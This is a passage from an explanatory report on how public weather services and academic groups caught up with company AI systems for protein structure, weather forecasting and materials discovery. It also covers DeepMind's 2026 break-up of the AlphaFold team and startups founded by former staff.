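His assessment has held up fairly well. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 predicted the structures of proteins combined with each other, with DNA and with small molecules. But Scientific American reported in 2026 that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how molecules will bind to them.

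Climate prediction is harder than weather forecasting for a similar reason. Nobody has measurements from a warmer future, and Dueben and Bauer doubted that a network could cope with events missing from its training data, such as an Arctic without summer ice. ECMWF has since found that a model trained only on present-day data learns to predict the present climate. Predicting whether a drug will work in patients may be more valuable than any problem in the table, but a clinical trial can take years and tests only one or a few treatments. Some important work has no target to optimise, including asking the right question, which Hassabis calls "the hardest part of science".

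### Inability or a failure to choose?

ECMWF could have moved first and chose not to. It had little experience with large neural networks, but it could have hired a few people with that experience. It committed to AI forecasting in the summer of 2023 and had its own model running by October, though by then it could build on designs that Keisler and DeepMind had published. Its decision to wait was defensible in 2020, when no AI model came close to a good physics-based one. But it mistakenly treated success as unlikely when it was very uncertain, and a small team would have cost little.

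Drug companies also chose not to move first, which may have been the right decision for their own businesses. The loss fell mostly on biology as a whole, which no drug company has a duty to advance.

Academic biologists had much less choice, since no professor could have ordered rival groups to merge. Public funders had more power. They had already backed large programmes to measure protein structures, including the Structural Genomics Initiative, which AlQuraishi credits with helping prepare the way for AlphaFold. But they tended to spread such programmes across many laboratories and never set up a single team like AlphaFold's to predict the structures.

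## How quickly public and academic groups caught up

Public and academic groups usually had something comparable within a year and a half of a company's breakthrough, and much of what they used came from the company itself. The lag depends on the starting point, which here is the company's first public result unless the text gives another. For example, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's contest results in November 2020 but did not publish the method until July 2021. A group that has seen only the results knows the problem can be solved. With the paper, it can rebuild the system, and with the trained parameters, or weights, it can skip most of the work.

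### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

David Baker's group took seven and a half months to publish RoseTTAFold, working from DeepMind's outline of its method rather than the full details. Like AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold passes information back and forth between different descriptions of the protein. It has three tracks, for the sequence, the distances between pairs of residues, and the coordinates in space. Its accuracy on the 2020 contest's proteins approached AlphaFold 2's. Even this university project had some funding from a large AI company, Microsoft.

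OpenFold, from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, matched AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had released the weights and the code for running its network but not the code for training it, so biologists could predict structures but couldn't retrain the network on new data or change one part and see what happened. OpenFold's developers wrote their own training code from the published description and released new weights in June 2022, 11 months after the paper and 19 after the contest. AlQuraishi's group could then run experiments that DeepMind had not, including the one on small training sets that Jumper later used to estimate the value of his team's research.

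### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 3, which handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs as well as proteins. Outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. Six months later DeepMind released the code, but it allowed the weights to be used only for non-commercial academic work. Drug companies therefore had a good reason to want a version they could use freely.

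The first group to catch up with AlphaFold 3 was another company, Chai Discovery, a startup with OpenAI among its investors. It released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after AlphaFold 3. On PoseBusters, a test of placing small molecules in proteins, Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time and AlphaFold 3 76%. Chai trained the model on 128 A100s for about 30 days, or 3,840 device-days. At the rate Keisler paid for his weather model, that would cost about $258,000, which is a lot for one university group but little for a national research programme.

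A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November 2024, six months after AlphaFold 3 appeared and only days after DeepMind released its code. Anyone, including drug companies, may use Boltz-1. MIT's next version, Boltz-2, came out in 2025 and also predicts how tightly a candidate drug binds to its target. The drug company Recursion helped develop it and supplied the supercomputer. *Structure Prediction*, a catalogue from the software vendor Tamarind Bio, lists Chai-1 and Boltz-2 as reproductions of AlphaFold 3. According to *An AlphaFold 4*, Briefly's digest of news coverage, models of this kind nearly match AlphaFold 3.

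OpenFold3 took much longer. Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, dates its release to October 2025, 17 months after AlphaFold 3. This release was a preview, which its developers did not yet consider equal to AlphaFold 3 at every task. Like the MIT group, they wanted others to be able to retrain the whole system, which was not possible with Chai-1 because it came without training code.

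The CASP contests show how thoroughly the field has adopted these models. In the 2024 round, predictors had at least partial success with every group of targets. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the fold of a single domain as "nearly solved", though details such as irregular segments remain difficult. AlphaFold 3 came out during that contest, and many groups built it into their own methods.

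According to CASP (2026), more than 100 research centres submitted predictions to the 2026 round. CASP presented the results at a conference that opened on 30 November. A joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and protein complexes, as Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* for the news agency Xinhua. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel on a Tianhe supercomputer, scores the candidate structures and picks the best.

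This is a strong result for two public institutions, but weaker evidence of independence. Mao and Yang do not name the engines. If the engines include AlphaFold or its reproductions, as many entries did in 2024, the team contributed mostly by finding more evolutionary data and choosing well among other people's predictions. The report covers only this team, so it doesn't show how companies did, if any entered.

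The health news site STAT reported that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep the CASP contest going for about a year, according to a user's July 2025 post on a forum run by Baker's laboratory (boboviz, 2025).

### Isomorphic Labs' private system

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, reported that its new system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules fit into proteins (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The test uses combinations unlike those in the training data, which matters because a new drug is by definition unfamiliar.

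The claimed lead is larger still for antibodies, the immune proteins that many modern drugs are based on. On a strict measure of how accurately each system predicts the contact between an antibody and its target, IsoDDE scored 2.3 times as high as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as high as Boltz-2, according to *Isomorphic Labs IsoDDE Doubles AlphaFold 3 Accuracy on Novel Protein-Ligand Structures* (2026). Dividing one figure by the other gives

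19.8 / 2.3 ≈ 8.6,

so on this measure AlphaFold 3 was itself more than eight times as successful as Boltz-2. Such a large ratio probably means that Boltz-2 almost never met the strict standard. But it suggests that the open models had caught up with AlphaFold 3 on average while remaining far behind on a task that drug companies care about.

The company ran these tests itself, and nobody outside it can repeat them. Scientific American reported that Isomorphic was keeping the system proprietary and that developers of open tools were left guessing how to match it. Isomorphic's 27-page technical report describes what IsoDDE can do but gives few details of how it works. After the 2020 contest, academics had an outline of the method and knew that a paper was coming. If IsoDDE performs as described, outsiders are behind again in the part of the field closest to drug discovery, and they have much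 less information to help them catch up.

### ECMWF's own AI model

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was the quickest public group to respond to GraphCast. It released FengWu in April 2023, less than four months after GraphCast, and reported better results than DeepMind's on most of the measures it compared. But the laboratory is a centre for AI research, so it had much the same skills as the companies.

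ECMWF had more catching up to do, but its first AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System) was running in real time by October 2023, ten months after GraphCast appeared. In *AIFS*, an article in ECMWF's newsletter, Lang, Alexe and colleagues wrote that they had "decided to follow the approach of Ryan Keisler and Google DeepMind's GraphCast". The first version had a one-degree grid, like Keisler's model. It already matched the leading company models on some standard upper-air measures, but its forecasts of temperature near the ground, where local detail matters more, were worse than those of ECMWF's physics-based model.

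In February 2024, ECMWF replaced the earlier version of AIFS with a quarter-degree one. By then ECMWF had begun to depart from GraphCast's design. It used a transformer in the central part of the network, where GraphCast passes messages along its mesh. AIFS also works directly on ERA5's grid, which spaces points more evenly around the globe than GraphCast's latitude–longitude grid and has about half as many (542,080).

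The updated model's training still followed DeepMind's recipe of gradually longer forecasts, according to *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). Training took about a week on 64 A100s, or 448 device-days. That is half of GraphCast's total and would cost about $30,000 at Keisler's price.

AIFS had errors roughly 10% lower than the physics-based model's through most of the lower atmosphere. The difference between AIFS and GraphCast was much smaller, and each sometimes did better than the other for weeks at a time. Like GraphCast, AIFS blurred its longer forecasts, did worse in the stratosphere and made tropical cyclones too weak.

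Reliable daily use took longer. ECMWF made AIFS operational in February 2025, 26 months after GraphCast's first paper. Much of that time went into work that a research paper can leave out, such as supplying data to users on schedule. ECMWF says it sent 130 gigabytes of customised AIFS forecasts to 46 sites around the world on the first full day.

### Forecasting several possible futures

Google also led on the next step, an AI ensemble, with GenCast in December 2023. ECMWF's AI ensemble went into operation 19 months later, in July 2025.

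ECMWF tried two ways of building it. One was diffusion, the method behind many image generators and also behind GenCast. The other was to train the network directly on a measure of ensemble quality, the continuous ranked probability score. If *X* and *X*′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble and *y* is what happened, the score is

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

Lower is better. The first term is the average error, and the second gives credit for variety within the ensemble.

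In the earlier example, a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 30 metres per second to one and leaving the other with 10. An ensemble whose forecasts for a town are all 20 is always wrong by 10 and has no variety, so it scores 10. If half the forecasts are 30 and half are 10, then half are exactly right and half are wrong by 20, so the average error is still 10. But two forecasts drawn at random also differ by 10 on average, and subtracting half that difference gives a score of 5. Unlike squared error, this score improves when the ensemble includes both outcomes.

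ECMWF found that this approach was more accurate than diffusion and needed less computing power. Google's newer ensembles use a related method, as Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) note in *WeatherNext 3*, their paper on the latest one.

WeatherNext 3 has put Google ahead again. In a six-week comparison in July and August 2026, its errors on upper-air variables were about 10% lower than those of ECMWF's upgraded ensemble during the first week of the forecast. Rasp and colleagues equate a 5% improvement over their previous model with about six more hours of useful forecast, so a 10% improvement might add roughly half a day. However, Google ran the test itself, six weeks is a short period, and the two systems had slightly different reference data.

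By the same comparison, ECMWF appears to have stayed roughly a year behind Google, even though both have improved. ECMWF's ensemble, upgraded in May 2026, forecast temperatures at weather stations about as accurately as WeatherNext 2, which Google had published about a year earlier. The ensemble was slightly worse on wind and did well on rain.

### A shared toolkit for weather services

ECMWF turned the AIFS code into Anemoi, a free software toolkit that it develops with national weather services across Europe. Ten of them joined at its launch in 2024. They all faced the same tasks, such as preparing data and spreading a training run over many chips, and few had enough specialists to do all of this work alone.

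*Introducing Anemoi*, by Dramsch, Raoult and colleagues, describes a software package for each stage of building and running a weather model. One converts weather archives into a form that a network can read quickly. Another builds the links between points on the map, and can reproduce GraphCast's combination of short and long links. Others supply the networks, train them and run the finished model on each day's weather. A meteorologist can change most of the training by editing a settings file rather than the program.

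Norway's weather service used this code to build a model with a "stretched" grid, fine over the Nordic countries and coarser elsewhere. The network learns from weather around the globe but concentrates its detail on the region the service is responsible for. ECMWF's *Anemoi* (2026) reports that Germany's weather service has put its own Anemoi model, AICON, into operation.

By July 2026, 17 national services were working with ECMWF on machine learning. *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* (Ehlert, 2026) mentions that the project includes shared pretrained models and shared access to ECMWF's GPUs. ECMWF more than doubled its supply of GPUs in 2025 by adding a cluster of 120. Some services still prepare data and check models partly by hand, and Ehlert writes that limited computing constrains many design decisions.

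Anemoi partly solves the problem AlQuraishi saw in academic biology, where small groups lacked engineers and kept their work to themselves. The weather services had an advantage over university groups because they seldom compete for publications and had shared forecasts and costs through ECMWF for decades.

### The American models that began as GraphCast

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) took a more direct route and adapted GraphCast to its own data, according to its *Change Log*. NOAA introduced the resulting model, AIGFS, in December 2025 as its first operational global AI model, three years after GraphCast appeared and ten months after AIFS became operational.

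NOAA needed far less training data because it started from DeepMind's weights. In *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on about 530 days of NOAA analyses, from March 2021 to September 2022, whereas DeepMind had trained the original on 39 years of ERA5 data. The NOAA team rented 32 H100 GPUs from Amazon's cloud and paid for the project partly with money from the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate and tax law.

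Even with the weights, the NOAA team had to write its own training code, as OpenFold's developers had done for AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind's code was too closely tied to the company's internal systems and had not been supplied. DeepMind staff did comment on the method. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes a similar adaptation using the Canadian weather service's analyses, and notes that earlier groups had not fully published the details needed to repeat their work.

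NOAA improved on GraphCast, the model it had borrowed. GraphCast's training penalises a slightly misplaced hurricane twice, once for the wind missing from the right place and once for the wind in the wrong place, so the network learns to predict weaker storms. NOAA changed the error measure to reduce this double penalty, and says its version, AIGFS, now predicts hurricane intensity about as well as its physics-based model. NOAA also combined 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones in an ensemble that beats either set alone on most measures, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

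NOAA may not depend on GraphCast for long. In *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, Frolov, Wang and colleagues expect the agency's future models to use Anemoi. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a newer experimental model, Nested-EAGLE, trained on NOAA's own global forecasts and its detailed forecasts for the United States.

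### Materials: better networks and Meta's data

Researchers at Cambridge, Berkeley and Germany's materials-testing institute set up Matbench Discovery, a public ranking where materials scientists can compare their networks. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test, in which a network predicts which of about 215,000 hypothetical crystals are stable. DFT calculations place about 33,000 of them on or below the convex hull of known materials.

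The usual score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the network's "stable" verdicts that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the stable crystals that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A network can't score well by labeling everything stable, which would give it low precision, or by labeling only a few safe cases stable, which would give it low recall.

A network trained on GNoME's data scores 0.829 in the ranking. DeepMind published its list of stable crystals but not the full set of calculations its networks had learned from, so academics couldn't train their own networks on those calculations. MACE-MPA-0, from a family of networks developed at Cambridge, passed that score with 0.852 in December 2024, 13 months after the GNoME paper. In April 2026 a version of Equiformer, a design that originated at MIT, reached 0.863 using only the older public dataset, MPtrj. Better design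 made up for having much less data, as MPtrj contains 1.58 million steps from the Materials Project's calculations, compared with 89 million for the GNoME network.

However, the top-ranked models all use the larger sets. Matbench Discovery listed these among its leading models on 25 November 2026. Half of its overall score comes from F1, and the rest comes from how well a model predicts crystals' shapes and vibrations.

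| Place | Model | Origin of the design | Overall score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | DeepModeling community, Beijing | 0.913 | 0.935 |
| 6 | EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM | MIT | 0.902 | 0.931 |
| 7 | GRACE-3L-OAM-L | Ruhr University Bochum | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | EPFL, Lausanne | 0.898 | 0.924 |
| 11 | eSEN-30M-OAM | Meta | 0.888 | 0.925 |
| 13 | Nequip-OAM-XL | Harvard | 0.886 | 0.906 |

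Meta had long dominated the ranking, but EPFL's PET-OAM-XL took first place in January 2026, ten months after Meta's eSEN entry. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre helped EPFL, and one of the model's developers says in EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* that without that support it would not have been "possible for us to compete with the giants".

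But the training data listed for each of the top 15 models, including EPFL's, contains OMat24, an open collection of about 100 million DFT calculations that Meta released in October 2024. Each list also contains MPtrj and sAlex, a selection from the academic Alexandria database.

### How much did OMat24 contribute?

Meta trained the same eSEN network, with about 30 million parameters, on two sets of data. The network scored 0.831 when trained on MPtrj alone and 0.925 when OMat24 and sAlex were added.

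The first version has a precision of 0.804 and a recall of 0.861, so it would find about 28,400 of the 33,000 stable crystals, miss 4,600, and wrongly classify 6,900 unstable ones as stable. The second has a precision of 0.928, which implies a recall of about 0.92. It would miss about 2,600 stable crystals and wrongly classify about 2,400 unstable ones as stable. A laboratory that relied on the second version's predictions would waste far fewer attempts, at least if DFT correctly identifies which crystals are stable.

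It would be wrong to credit the whole 0.094 to OMat24, because sAlex was added at the same time. To isolate OMat24's contribution, one would need the score of an eSEN network trained on MPtrj and sAlex without it. Call this score *S*. OMat24 then adds

0.925 − *S*

If adding sAlex alone left *S* at 0.831, OMat24 would account for the full 0.094 increase. If sAlex alone raised *S* to 0.900, OMat24 would account for only 0.025. OMat24's contribution is therefore at most 0.094, provided that adding sAlex doesn't make the network worse. The ranking has no entry for eSEN trained with sAlex but without OMat24, so the actual contribution could be anywhere below that limit.

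Results from another network suggest that the academic data may have mattered a lot. ORB v2, from the startup Orbital Materials, scored 0.765 when trained on MPtrj and 0.880 when the company added Alexandria, with the same number of parameters and no OMat24. A Meta network trained on MPtrj and OMat24, but not Alexandria, reached 0.917. Alexandria and OMat24 can evidently each produce a large gain without the other, and the two gains probably overlap.

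Other networks on the ranking also come in pairs, and the gain from adding both datasets varies widely.

| Network | F1 with MPtrj only | F1 with OMat24 and sAlex added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE-2L | 0.691 | 0.880 | 0.189 |
| NequIP-L | 0.761 | 0.893 | 0.132 |
| MACE-SOYO | 0.777 | 0.903 | 0.126 |
| eSEN-30M | 0.831 | 0.925 | 0.094 |
| MatRIS-10M | 0.847 | 0.921 | 0.074 |
| EquiformerV3+DeNS | 0.863 | 0.931 | 0.068 |

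The weakest networks gained the most from the larger datasets. The F1 gap between the best and worst networks was 0.172 with the old dataset and 0.051 with the larger ones. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable because F1 cannot exceed 1, and the larger datasets also require more computing. Still, a group with a mediocre design and the larger datasets would beat a group with the best design and only the old dataset.

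### Which ties loosened

The table shows how long public and academic groups took to catch up and what they used from the companies' work. It includes both research models and operational services, and the services take longer to develop.

| Company result | Follower | Lag in months | What the follower used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7.5 | Outline of the method |
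| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 | Full published method |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 | Published design |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | OpenFold3 preview, October 2025 | 17 | Published design |
| GraphCast, December 2022 | AIFS in real time, October 2023 | 10 | Design and training recipe |
| GraphCast, December 2022 | AIFS in operation, February 2025 | 26 | Training recipe and parts of the design |
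| GraphCast, December 2022 | AIGFS in operation, December 2025 | 36 | Trained weights |
| GenCast, December 2023 | AIFS ensemble in operation, July 2025 | 19 | Proof that it could work; a different method |
| GNoME, November 2023 | MACE-MPA-0, December 2024 | 13 | Public data, none of it GNoME's |
| Meta's eSEN-30M-OAM, March 2025 | PET-OAM-XL, January 2026 | 10 | Meta's OMat24 |

These lags do not measure how long the science would have taken without the companies, because nearly every follower knew that the problem was solvable and most had read the solution. AlQuraishi estimated that academics would have needed at least five or six years to match AlphaFold 2 on their own, which is compatible with Baker's group coming close in under eight months.

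Public and academic groups have reduced their dependence on company models most in European weather forecasting. ECMWF and its partners now have their own code, weights and training data, and could continue if Google stopped publishing. Google still relies on ECMWF. WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images directly, but Google trained it largely on ECMWF's data and starts its forecasts from ECMWF's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. American forecasters are further behind, since their operational model is still based on DeepMind's weights.

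In protein science, academics can now build and retrain their own versions of the published AlphaFold models, though companies have helped with money and computing. They can't do the same with systems whose details companies have not published, such as IsoDDE.

University groups in materials science now depend on companies for data rather than models. Several have built networks that outperform Meta's, but they used calculations that Meta paid for. Those calculations, released as OMat24, are public, so the groups can keep using them whatever Meta does next. For a larger or more accurate successor, someone would need to pay for perhaps another hundred million calculations.

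## What happens when AI companies change their priorities

Other groups can keep using the data and models a company has released, but the company can stop working on the next version at any time. On 29 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

Most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work inside the company over the previous year, according to *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had been full-time DeepMind staff had left. DeepMind confirmed the internal moves. Some researchers went to projects built around Gemini, Google's large language model, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Another group joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's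 drug-discovery company.

The break-up was less sudden than it sounds. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Nor is a quarter a large share to lose over several years. If a fraction *r* of the 2021 paper's authors left each year, losing a quarter of them in five years means that

(1 − *r*)⁵ = 0.75,

so *r* is about 5.6%, which is not obviously high for a technology company. This is only a rough guide, because the newspaper's count covers more than one paper.

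Who left matters more than how many people left. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, announced in June that he was leaving Google for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, are joining him there. Earlier in the year, Jumper and Adler had moved to "Code Strike", a Google team set up to improve the company's AI coding tools. So Jumper had stopped working on proteins, at least as his main job, before he left Google.

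The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* notes that neither Jumper nor Anthropic has disclosed his new role. But Anthropic is investing in biology. In April it paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a startup with fewer than ten employees, most of them computational biologists who had worked at the drug company Genentech. That is about 15 times the $26 million that the AlphaFold team's salaries might have cost over four years. Few universities or public institutes could compete for people at such prices.

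### Was the work finished, or just unprofitable?

John Moult of CASP told Scientific American that the break-up was "not surprising", because DeepMind had done what it set out to do. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed earlier methods that helped lead to AlphaFold, said she would have done the same because the work was finished.

Moult also doubted that biologists would lose much, because other groups had already built their own versions of AlphaFold. DeepMind's prediction server and public database are still available. The database is so large because of a meeting in 2021. DeepMind had planned to have biologists submit one sequence at a time and wait for a structure, as was usual in the field, but Demis Hassabis worked out during the meeting that predicting every known protein in advance would be less trouble. At his rough figure of ten seconds each, 200 million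 proteins would take about a year on 63 machines. A small team at the European Bioinformatics Institute now adds newly discovered sequences every year, so the database doesn't depend on the old AlphaFold team.

But Moult was talking about the problem DeepMind had set itself. He said that related problems, such as how molecules bind to a protein that changes shape, are not fully solved. Alphabet now does most of its work on binding at Isomorphic Labs, which keeps its best system private. Biologists can still use AlphaFold, but they may not get a free successor to it.

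Money may also have played a part. Scientific American reported that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free had caused friction inside Google because the system earned so little.

Moult and Marks give a good reason for DeepMind to stop working on protein structures, but competition better explains why two of the team's leading members, Jumper and Adler, moved from science to coding tools. Businesses pay for these tools, and Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in developing them. If the team had moved on only because its task was finished, one would expect its members to take up other scientific problems, as many did in enzymes, fusion and genomics.

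### From grand challenges to research assistants

For nine years DeepMind had organised its scientific work around "grand challenges", each with one concrete goal. Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads its AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems that can help scientists with many kinds of work, and it wants later versions to automate parts of research.

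Accounts differ on how big a change this is. The Decoder describes the old approach as abandoned, while PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes Kohli as adding the Gemini systems to the work on single problems. DeepMind said the moves reflected its evolving scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). The PYMNTS account fits the facts better, because enzyme design is a narrow problem and Google was still releasing narrow systems in 2026, including WeatherNext 3 for weather and AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change at one position in a DNA sequence is likely to be harmful.

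These projects now have to compete with Gemini for staff and chips. A research assistant based on Gemini also has a commercial advantage over AlphaFold, because Google can sell the same product to laboratories in every field. Kohli's job has moved in this direction. A week before the news of the break-up, Kohli and Narain (2026) announced in *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* that Google would commit $40 million to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for using AI in science. Kohli signed the post as both a DeepMind vice-president and chief scientist of Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing.

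Google reorganised DeepMind's management on 5 August, a week after the news. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs and plans to spend more time there.

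Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that employees saw the change as moving power from DeepMind's base in London to Google's headquarters in California. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes memos in which Hassabis said he wanted time for "the big picture" and Kavukcuoglu said his main concern was a clear path to delivering the plans for Gemini, whose next flagship model was months late. Hassabis, who chose protein folding as a project, no longer directs most of the people who could take on a similar one.

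Beliefs about general AI probably matter here too. In the conversation that Hassabis and Manyika published earlier in 2026, Hassabis did not think current systems were close to general intelligence, and expected AI to be a tool for scientists for the next decade or so. In his August memo he wrote that general intelligence felt "close at hand". Suppose a narrow project takes four years, and a general system could solve the same problem in *T* years. The narrow project then brings the result forward by

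*T* − 4 years.

That is 11 years if *T* is 15, but only one year if *T* is 5. A company that comes to expect general AI soon therefore has less reason to start another project like AlphaFold, even if it values science as much as before. But the company could underestimate *T*, and then everyone who needed the result would have to wait longer for it.

### The slower path Hassabis wanted

Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In 2026, Abram asked him in *The hardest problem AI ever solved* what the faster course had gained and lost.

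He replied that ideally the best scientists would have developed general AI together, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. This might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, laboratories could have built many narrow systems like AlphaFold, which would have given people new medicines, materials and sources of energy. He expected these narrow systems to use algorithms developed for general AI, so his plan didn't completely separate the two kinds of research.

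He said two things got in the way. Language turned out to be easier than even optimists had expected. He had thought AI might need up to three more breakthroughs to handle concepts and abstractions, but transformers with some reinforcement learning were enough. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity started what he called a "ferocious" commercial race, in addition to the rivalry between the United States and China.

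He also saw advantages in the way things went. Progress has been faster, the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss.

His account describes what he would have preferred, and he was leading one of the competitors. It can't show that the slower path was ever available. DeepMind also published a good deal of narrow science after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, including GraphCast, GNoME and AlphaFold 3, so the race did not stop such work, though it may well have reduced the amount. His account is more useful as evidence about motives. The head of the laboratory that made three of the six systems wanted to make more like them, and says commercial pressure pushed the field in another direction.

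### From Meta to a biology charity

Meta had made a similar change three years earlier. In late 2022 it unveiled ESMFold, which predicted protein structures with a language model trained on protein sequences and was 60 times faster than AlphaFold but less accurate. In spring 2023 Meta shut the project down and laid off about a dozen researchers, as The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* reported. The company was cutting costs and wanted to focus on AI products it could sell.

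Alexander Rives, who had led the team, co-founded EvolutionaryScale to continue the work. In June 2024 the company announced $142 million in funding. According to Quartz, the investors included Lux Capital, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA's venture arm. Rives told Fortune (2024) that the sum reflected the computing the models needed, which he compared with other work at the frontier of AI. This approach to proteins was much more expensive than AlphaFold 2's.

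In November 2025 the EvolutionaryScale team moved again, to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, who had cut the team as head of Meta. Biohub made Rives its head of science and said it would expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028 (Biohub, 2025). Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has more than twice as many chips, but biologists have to share it with physicists and climate researchers. If the work divided perfectly, 10,000 A100 GPUs could repeat the training of Chai-1, the startup model that matched AlphaFold 3, in just over nine hours.

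The first large result came in June 2026, when Biohub released a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences and ESMFold2, which predicts structures from what the language model has learned. ESMFold2 relies on what it learned about evolution during training, so it doesn't have to look up a protein's relatives for each prediction as AlphaFold 2 does. Biohub also used the system to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of these designs worked, as did 15% to 29% of designs based on antibodies, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

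The models are open source, and the team used them to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, more than four times as many as in AlphaFold's database. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reports that the atlas will be free to use. The work survived after Meta changed its priorities only because investors and then a charity funded it.

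### The startups from Google

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME and ran Google's research team for materials and chemistry, also left to start a company, Periodic Labs. His co-founder was Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI and one of the creators of ChatGPT. The company announced $300 million in initial funding in September 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised it. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and NVIDIA, Jeff Bezos and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also invested.

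Periodic Labs wants to automate scientific discovery in general, a much broader goal than GNoME's search for stable crystals. The headline of 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) gives Fedus's view that AI should go into the laboratory after mathematics. The article came out days after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with proofs that a computer can check. A computer can't check a new material in that way, which was the main weakness of GNoME's list. A company that can make the compounds it predicts would therefore have an advantage.

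Dean left Google after 27 years and started Discovery Loop on the day Hassabis changed jobs. His co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had advised the AlphaFold team. They intend to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company they could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. But Alphabet is an investor and will supply the cloud computing. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the funding, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

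| Organisation | Where its leaders worked before | Main source of money | Source of computing, or investors that sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolutionaryScale | Meta | Venture capital, $142 million | Amazon and NVIDIA among the investors |
| Biohub's AI group | EvolutionaryScale | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Its own, with 10,000 GPUs planned by 2028 |
| Periodic Labs | DeepMind and OpenAI | Venture capital, $300 million | NVIDIA among the investors |
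| Discovery Loop | Google | Venture capital and Alphabet | Alphabet's cloud |

People who leave large AI companies still depend on the companies that sell chips and cloud services. NVIDIA has repeatedly invested in their startups. For example, its venture arm joined a $50 million investment in a materials startup in May 2026, according to Kahn (2026), *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*. These investments make sense for NVIDIA even if a startup fails, because such companies spend much of the money they raise on computing.

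Biohub is the only one of the four that counts as a domain institute. The two companies founded by people from Google have broader aims than those of the narrow systems their founders worked on, so Google's change of priorities has not simply moved the same projects elsewhere. Chinese companies may also be changing their priorities. 字母榜, a Chinese technology outlet, wrote in July 2026 that ByteDance and others were reconsidering the role of their scientific AI teams as competition used up more of their resources.

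### Do general models replace narrow ones?

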